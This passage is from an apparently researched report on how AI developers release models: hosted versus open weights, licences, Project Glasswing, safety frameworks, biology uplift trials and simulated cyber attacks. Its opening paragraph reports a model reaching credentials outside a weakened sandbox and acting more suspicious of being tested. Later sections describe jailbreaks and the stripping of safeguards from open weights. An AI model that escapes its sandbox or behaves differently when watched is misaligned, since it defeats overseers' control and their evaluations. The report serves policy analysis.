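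Anthropic has tested for similar behaviour. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of the tasks had no other solution. The rate for Mythos 5.2, released five months later, was 3.1%. However, the newer model more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in real use than this figure suggests.

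With restricted release, the developer knows who its users are, and a suspended organisation cannot simply sign up again under another e-mail address. Monitoring matters more here because vetted users often get a model with fewer filters. But it can conflict with privacy, since a bank or a security firm may not want an AI company to store descriptions of its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a compromise. The company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and is preparing a system to monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, some vetted customers whose contracts already rule out data retention can keep those terms. If one of them misused the model, Anthropic would have much less evidence to examine.

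A developer that hands over a copy of the weights, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, loses most of this control even though it chose the recipient. The copy can also leak. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If 100 recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%.

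A public hosted model leaves the developer with the same technical controls as a restricted one. However, suspending accounts is less effective because anyone can create one, and people can get around geographical limits, as the Russian drone team did. Repairs are easier. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic tightened Fable's filters on its own servers, and every user got the new version at once.

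None of this works with open weights. The developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers have no reason to install it. Toh and Jain conclude from several studies that anyone with modest resources can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. They also point out that tests before release apply to one particular model, while people go on to use thousands of untested modified versions. A developer can try to anticipate this by testing its model with the safeguards removed. That shows what an attacker could do with the original weights, but not what the model could do after further training or with new tools.

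### Why a licence cannot replace technical control

A developer that publishes weights can attach a licence, but most licences for open-weight models do not restrict use. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use, change and redistribute a model for any purpose, covered 61.4% of them. Only 21.2% came with a policy against certain uses. Permissive licences omit such policies because of a principle of open-source licensing. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that discriminate against a field of activity, including those that ban weapons work.

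Some developers publish a separate policy alongside a permissive licence. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but their licences and documentation don't mention it. Users who have never seen the policy have not agreed to it, and the licence has already given them broader rights. Chae and colleagues add that US courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. A licence's own restrictions may also be weaker than they appear, because open-source licences rely on copyright, which requires a human author, and a court might decide that no human wrote the billions of numbers in a model.

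Meta's terms for Llama avoid some of these problems because the licence itself includes an acceptable use policy, which forbids uses related to the military, warfare and espionage, among others. In November 2024, however, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had used an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy.

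Meta seems to have had little recourse. It could have sued for breach of the licence, but the researchers might have obtained the file from someone else and never accepted Meta's terms. If Meta had won in California, it would have needed Chinese courts to enforce the judgment against a military institute. Even an order to delete the model would have achieved little, since nobody could check whether every copy was gone. Reuters found this project only because the researchers had described it in a published paper, so a secret project would probably have stayed unknown.

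*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case as evidence that access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions on them. The case is weaker evidence that Llama gave the Chinese military an important advantage, because the model was small and already outdated, and the researchers had trained it further on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work. Until then, Meta's ban on military use had probably restrained American defence companies more than the Chinese military, because the companies had assets a court could reach and reputations to protect. Use restrictions can work against such companies but do little against a foreign army or a criminal.

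### Project Glasswing and Astra

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic expected other models to have similar abilities soon, perhaps in the hands of people who would not use them safely, and it wanted to give defenders time to repair important software first.

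Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, among the organisations that got the model at launch. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers often maintain code that large companies depend on.

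By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was extending the project to about 150 more organisations. The number does not show how much safer the software became, because somebody has to confirm each flaw and write a fix, and users then have to install it. A published fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then look for computers still running the old version.

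The head start was also short. Saebo and colleagues note that OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 to the public, with similar or slightly better cyber abilities. As with GPT-2, a developer could decide when to release its own model but had no control over anyone else's. A few weeks can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix the most widely used software.

Anthropic has kept the division it introduced in June between Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. It set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously at launch, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Organisations working in cybersecurity or life sciences can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Business customers can get more limited access through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan their own code and suggest repairs,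 described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. They don't have to join the cyber verification programme, presumably because this tool is harder to misuse than unrestricted access to the model.

OpenAI followed a similar plan with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. It planned to let more defenders use them later through its Daybreak Blue programme, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated*.

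This arrangement is less strict than the original Project Glasswing. In April, an outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview needed a partner's account. Anyone can sign up for Fable, so only the filters keep an attacker from using the abilities Anthropic reserves for vetted users, and the June jailbreak showed that filters can fail.

### Why filters struggle with attack and defence

To repair a flaw in a program, a defender has to know where it is and what an attacker could do with it, and an attacker needs the same information. Saebo and colleagues divided 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities into three stages to find out where models start refusing. At the first stage, the model explains a flaw. At the second, it writes a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. At the third, it writes an exploit, which uses the flaw to take over a computer or steal data, for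 example. They counted all explanations as safe and all exploits as risky.

Proofs of concept are difficult to classify. Defenders use them to convince a software company that a flaw exists and to check that a repair works, but they range from demonstrations that only make a program crash to nearly complete attacks. Three security experts rated them on a four-point scale by how little work it would take to turn them into a weapon, and the researchers treated the top two levels as risky. In more than one in six pairwise comparisons, the two experts disagreed about whether a demonstration was risky. Because of this disagreement, a filter has no clear human standard to match.

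The line still mattered. When the researchers gave the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash working demonstrations from the top level, it turned 26 of 27 into exploits. Without them, it succeeded with 15. Refusing to provide such demonstrations would have deprived an attacker of real help, though the model could often succeed without it.

Five of the seven closed models in the study refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. They completed 62% to 68% of the safe tasks and 59% to 64% of the risky ones, so they were more useful to both defenders and attackers. During the July attack, leading closed models refused some of the work Hugging Face needed for its defence, and the company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

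Developers look for simpler tests that separate defenders from attackers. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic lets Opus 5, a less restricted model than Fable, look for flaws in source code but not in binaries, the compiled form in which companies usually distribute programs. The restriction makes some sense because companies have the source code of their own products, while outsiders often have only the binary. But attackers can also read open-source code, and a hospital checking a program it bought may have only the binary.

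The filters are less precise in biology. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the weaker Opus 5, Help Net Security reports. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If both are true, more than half of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless requests.

Verification programmes instead check who is asking. A security firm and a criminal may type the same words, but only the firm has clients who have asked it to test their systems. These checks should reduce wrongful refusals, but they require the developer to decide who deserves access. They also give criminals a reason to steal vetted users' accounts, so the developer still needs to monitor those accounts.

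### What developers promise before a release

No US law requires government approval before a developer releases a model, so the developer's own safety framework largely determines when a model is ready. Zhang describes these frameworks as if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has passed a certain level of dangerous ability, the developer must introduce certain safeguards or restrict access. Nearly all the frameworks cover a model's offensive cyber abilities and its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

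OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model rated "High" could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could create new ways of causing such harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. The 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a far higher threshold than California's 50 deaths or serious injuries.

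At OpenAI, employees on a Safety Advisory Group assess whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In November 2026, OpenAI said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before public release. It added that the advisory group "may" review these decisions, which leaves room for exceptions.

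Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, assigned models to safety levels, each with required protections against misuse and theft. It originally included a stricter promise to pause development of any model that became too dangerous for the available protections until the necessary ones were ready. Senior executives judged whether the company had met its requirements.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this pledge so that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish Risk Reports on its models and safeguards, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with its plans for improving them.

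The argument for the change resembles the prisoner's dilemma between states. If the most careful company stops while its competitors continue, the world gets equally dangerous models from less careful developers, and the careful company loses its influence over the industry. But the new condition removes the promise in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead and developers are most tempted to skip safeguards. Anthropic also decides for itself how large its lead is. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

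It has also become harder to tell whether a model meets the condition that triggers these commitments. Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to get a clear answer about the next level of danger with current tests. A developer that cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold can assume that it has and pay for the safeguards, or wait for proof and risk finding out too late.

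Companies can also change a safety framework while a model is approaching the limits it sets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level. New safeguards are expensive, and Constantin puts the additional computing cost of OpenAI's monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI had good reasons to learn from the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is a useful correction or merely convenient for the company.

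The frameworks have had some effect. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI paused some of its internal training and held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The decisions probably cost both companies revenue. They are good evidence that developers sometimes delay a model voluntarily, but not that developers would do so if a competitor were about to overtake them. Other developers have done less. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta published its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own framework.

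California's law makes these promises partly binding on large developers. The attorney general could punish a company for breaking a promise, but the company can withdraw the promise without penalty if it publishes its revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments in four layers:

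- controls that monitor a model during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

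The external auditor is the main addition, because under most developers' frameworks the company judges its own compliance. According to CNA, the signatories also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. Their deadline for hiring an auditor comes a year or more before Illinois will require audits. But a company picks its own auditor, and the accord prescribes no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two auditors could therefore apply very different standards, and a company could choose the more lenient one. The accord also sets no danger level above which a company must withhold a model, and no penalty for ignoring its auditor.

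The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models. An auditor could examine how they test a model and whether they remove dangerous material from its training data. But once the weights are public, the companies can no longer monitor how people use the model, so an auditor would have nothing to check under this part of the accord.

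## Evidence on how much public release adds to weapons risk

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so a developer has to estimate their marginal risk before releasing them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the increase or decrease in a risk relative to existing alternatives. It can be negative, because a model may help defenders more than attackers.

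Estimates of the added risk depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a company publishes a model that answers questions about pathogens as well as the best existing open-weight model does. The release adds almost no risk compared with other open models. It adds more compared with a hosted model, because people can use the published model without filters or monitoring. If the baseline is a search engine, the release adds whatever help language models give in general.

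Comparing each new model only with the last one can also hide how much the risk has grown over many releases. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 10%, the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high, although each increase may have looked acceptable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn developers about this effect in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models, so the warning applies to their own releases.

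Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for estimating marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, lists its six steps:

- specify who might cause which harm, and how;
- estimate the risk that exists without open models;
- examine the existing defences;
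- present evidence of what the release adds;
- assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

For example, a model that helps a criminal write better fraudulent e-mails may add little risk, because he can already copy old ones and e-mail providers block many of them based on the sender's address, however well they are written. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier work on cyber attacks and biological weapons and found the research insufficient to measure the marginal risk. The studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions, which explained some of the disagreement between them.

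The fourth step is the hardest. A good study compares people who have the model with similar people who have only existing tools, on a task as close to the real harm as safety allows. Testing the model alone shows what it can do but not how much it helps someone. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

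The closest study to this standard in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI, and the other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial gives some idea of how much a model without safeguards would help.

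The tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its known genetic sequence, and used a type of virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. It also had more members reach each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

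Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true effect is within this range, which runs from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to somewhat more than a doubling. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

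The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a large effect.

The number of successful attacks to expect depends on how many people try, as well as on how much a model helps each of them. If 1,000 people attempt an attack and 0.2% succeed, there are two successful attacks. Making each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed raises the number to 2.8. If easy access to a model also doubles the number of people who try, it rises to 5.6. A trial in which researchers tell everyone to attempt the task cannot measure how many more people would try.

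### Why the trial does not settle the question for newer models

The models in the trial often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and people can connect them to specialised biology software or automated laboratory equipment. The participants may also have underused the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. There seems to be no comparable public trial with models from 2026.

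However, better test scores alone would not prove that newer models help novices more. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models now outperform PhD-level experts by up to 60% on some open-ended chemistry and biology questions. Models first matched the experts in 2024, a year before the trial, yet the novices still gained little or nothing on the core sequence. The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the stages into one project. A model that removes none of these obstacles may add little to the risk from a lone novice.

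Experienced teams are different from novices. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That uplift is compatible with the trial, because trained scientists already have equipment and practical skills, and they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. There are far fewer such teams than novices, but each is much more likely to succeed.

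Anthropic was assessing its own model when it gave this warning, and it could have mixed motives, since the warning makes the product look impressive but also invites regulation. The warning still matters for public release, because if somebody published the weights of a similar model, a well-resourced team could remove the safeguards.

### OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate this kind of risk before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Its researchers trained gpt-oss further, as a capable attacker might, to make it as good as possible at harmful biology and cyber tasks. They then compared the result with other open and closed models.

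Zhang reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models in the comparison were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them, and went ahead with the release.

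This approach suits open weights much better than testing the model as released, because the safeguards are easy to remove. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove them and repost the model for people who lack the skill to do so. A developer therefore has to consider what the most capable user could turn the weights into.

OpenAI's comparison with other open models shows only whether releasing gpt-oss added risk. If Kimi K2 was already dangerous, an equally capable model would also be dangerous, even though releasing it would add little risk. The test also measured knowledge, and the laboratory trial suggests that knowledge does not easily lead to successful experiments. On the other hand, OpenAI could only simulate attackers with the tools and training methods of August 2025, and later attackers may have better ones.

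### Attacks on simulated networks

A model can carry out much of a cyber attack by itself, so tests of the model alone reflect the real harm more closely than they do in biology. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers. It estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, has to find its own way through, and usually gets ten separate attempts.

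The results in the table come from several rounds of testing. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports the results for Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview. The other figures are from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

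| Model | Weights | Attempts that completed the attack | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | 6 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Leading US models in summer 2026 | Closed | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | None | 11 |
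| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate between about 0.3% and 45%. The average number of steps and a separate test are better evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models. The separate test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, but Kimi K3 did so in none.

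The simulation makes attacks easier because its designers planted a route through the network, it has no defenders or defensive tools, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker. Suppose instead that each of the 32 steps carried a 5% risk that defenders would notice the intruder and remove them. The chance of getting through undetected would be 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that completes 60% of undefended attacks would then succeed about 12% of the time. These figures are invented, and real networks can differ a lot from them. For example, a company with nobody watching its network at night may be almost as exposed as the simulation.

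AISI has since built harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted route. GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would break in.

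Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but still no security team, and its designers had switched off one of Windows' main defences for technical reasons. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach protected systems more easily than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI considers its result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

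Neither simulation measures marginal risk directly, because AISI did not compare attackers who had a model with attackers who had only ordinary tools. The costs give some idea of the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168. Anyone who can pay an expert for several days could already attack a small network, so such a model adds the most for people who can't afford an expert or who want to attack hundreds of networks at once.

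AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Users of the public version don't get the help the models gave in those tests, but they would get it from an open-weight model of equal ability. The added risk from open weights therefore depends partly on when such a model appears.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that matched an open model's score and counting the months between the two releases. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and Epoch's newer *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, cover only cyber abilities. CAISI has made its own comparisons.

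| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (2026), May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
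| Barry, latest | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates vary because they use different models and tests. Estimates from CAISI and Epoch AI in the same month differed by a factor of two. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but almost seven months behind on The Last Ones, which requires a model to pursue a plan for much longer. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap had narrowed. Barry's figure gives little reason to think it is still narrowing.

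A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, because progress is uneven. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 came out three months after Mythos Preview and was still far behind the leading closed models. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so if a lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027.

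There is less evidence on biology. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received.

The largest open models are also hard to run. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse risk from the most capable open models to come mostly from well-resourced attackers. But this barrier is not very high, since people can rent chips by the hour and smaller models tend to catch up later.

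### Records of misuse

Most of the detailed public cases of misuse involve hosted models. Anthropic alone has described several weapons projects and espionage against more than 20 organisations, all using Claude. The best-known case involving open weights is ChatBIT, a Chinese military research project based on Llama, but it is unclear whether anyone used it in an operation. In other cases, the type of model is unknown. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not identify the models.

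These records cannot show which type of model attackers use more. Anthropic found its cases by monitoring its own service, and the developer of an open-weight model has nothing comparable to monitor. Suppose attackers misuse hosted models 100 times and open ones 1,000 times. If providers detect and publish 30% of the hosted cases, while outsiders discover 1% of the open ones, the public record will show 30 cases with hosted models and 10 with open ones, even though attackers misused open models ten times as often.

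Researchers can reduce this bias a little. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring similar hosted models for abuse and examining modified versions that people share publicly. Investigators can also look for traces of a model after an attack, as they did in the wreckage of the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. But an attacker who runs a model on private computers and then deletes it may leave no evidence of which model they used.

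Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. Their warning is statistically sound. If catastrophic attacks occur at a constant average rate, two years without one rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year, at 95% confidence. Most people would consider a far lower rate intolerable. The models available in past years were also weaker than the ones developers are publishing now.

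Evidence of no harm must set an upper limit on the effect. The laboratory trial partly does this, because its interval makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models more than tripled a novice's chance of success at a typical task. For newer models, researchers would need to repeat the trial with many more people. If 6.6% of participants succeed without AI, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

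## Weighing the benefits and harms of release

A developer cannot decide whether to publish a model from an estimate of marginal risk alone. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and that it leaves out the downsides of not releasing.

Supporters and critics of open release disagree less than their public arguments suggest. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make the best-known case for withholding models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, but they accept that openness has so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI. They argue that some future models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". Few people object to open weights for small models, so the dispute is mainly about the most capable ones.

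### The case for openness

Outsiders can study a model properly only if they can look inside it and change it. To test whether safeguards survive further training, for example, a researcher has to train the model further. The provider of a hosted model decides which experiments it allows, and may retire the model before anyone can repeat them. Some research also needs a model without filters. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic comments that most hosted models would refuse to write. Access to the weights is not enough for some research, because without the training data, researchers cannot tell where a model's bias came from or whether the data included the questions in a test.

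Seger and colleagues think developers could get much of this benefit by giving vetted researchers special access, or by paying members of the public who report dangerous behaviour. OpenAI offered $20,000 in credits for reports about ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but they revealed few problems that its own testers had missed. Special access has the same weakness as the audits in the White House accord, because the company picks its own examiners. Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to consider mandatory audits.

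Open weights can also help defenders, as they did when closed models refused some of Hugging Face's work on the July break-in. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that because Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, it could also analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers without sending them to an outside AI company. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model of one's own in reserve. A provider could meet part of this need with an emergency mode for identified responders, as Commey suggests, but the responders would still depend on the provider's permission.

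Open-weight models can also cost less to run, which makes them easier to afford for small charities and small criminal groups alike. Meta reported in 2024 that developers could run Llama 3.1 on their own infrastructure for about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, a long run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus at advertised prices and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

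Open weights make poorer countries less dependent on foreign suppliers. Local developers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, and a hospital can use it without sending patient records abroad. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, its foreign users had no say. They could have kept using a model they had downloaded. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, and a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They admit that direct evidence on the economic effect of open weights is limited.

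However, the largest models may do little for these users. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, far more than most hospitals have. Smaller open models are more useful to these users and usually less dangerous, so the potential benefit to poorer countries is a stronger argument for openness in general than for releasing the most powerful models.

Finally, openness spreads power. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will discuss or refuse, which matters more as people come to rely on such models for information. Anyone with a model's weights can set different limits. Having a variety of models also makes society less vulnerable to shared flaws. Kapoor and colleagues compare dependence on a few models with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which affected a large share of the world's computers because they used similar processors. A handful of companies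 still supply the chips, so open weights do not remove every concentration of power. But restricted access can replace this benefit less well than the others, because somebody still has to decide who gets access.

### The case for withholding

A developer cannot take back a model after publishing it. When the evidence is poor, this is a reason to wait, since the developer can still publish the model later. But waiting also delays the benefits to people who would have used the model well.

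Publication also lets attackers use a model they could not afford to train. Seger and colleagues estimate that Llama 2's largest version cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour.

An attacker often needs only one success. Suppose a company's software has 20 serious flaws, and its engineers have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In computer security, defenders can partly compensate with several layers of protection, so that one flaw does not give an intruder access to everything. They can also scan their own systems before an attacker does. Someone trying to start an epidemic faces fewer layers of protection, and one success could be enough even after many failed attempts.

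Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards of others. In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The method also worked against GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were secret.

Even users who mean no harm may prefer an unsafe version of a model. Software updates usually fix faults that could hurt the user, so people have a reason to install them, but safety updates to a model often remove an ability. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone who makes nude art with an image generator and would lose that option by updating.

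In September 2026, Toh and Jain proposed publishing the weights of teaching models with deliberately limited abilities, requiring registration for more capable research models, and giving the most powerful models only to vetted organisations. A public body would assign each model to a category. This would preserve many of the benefits of openness, but the body would have to keep moving models between categories as defences improved. It could also do little if a foreign developer published a model equivalent to one it had restricted.

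Companies on both sides of the debate over release profit from what they recommend. Commey points out that keeping a model closed protects its developer's subscription revenue even if secrecy doesn't improve security. Releasing a model openly can attract users or undercut a competitor, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

### When publication favours defence

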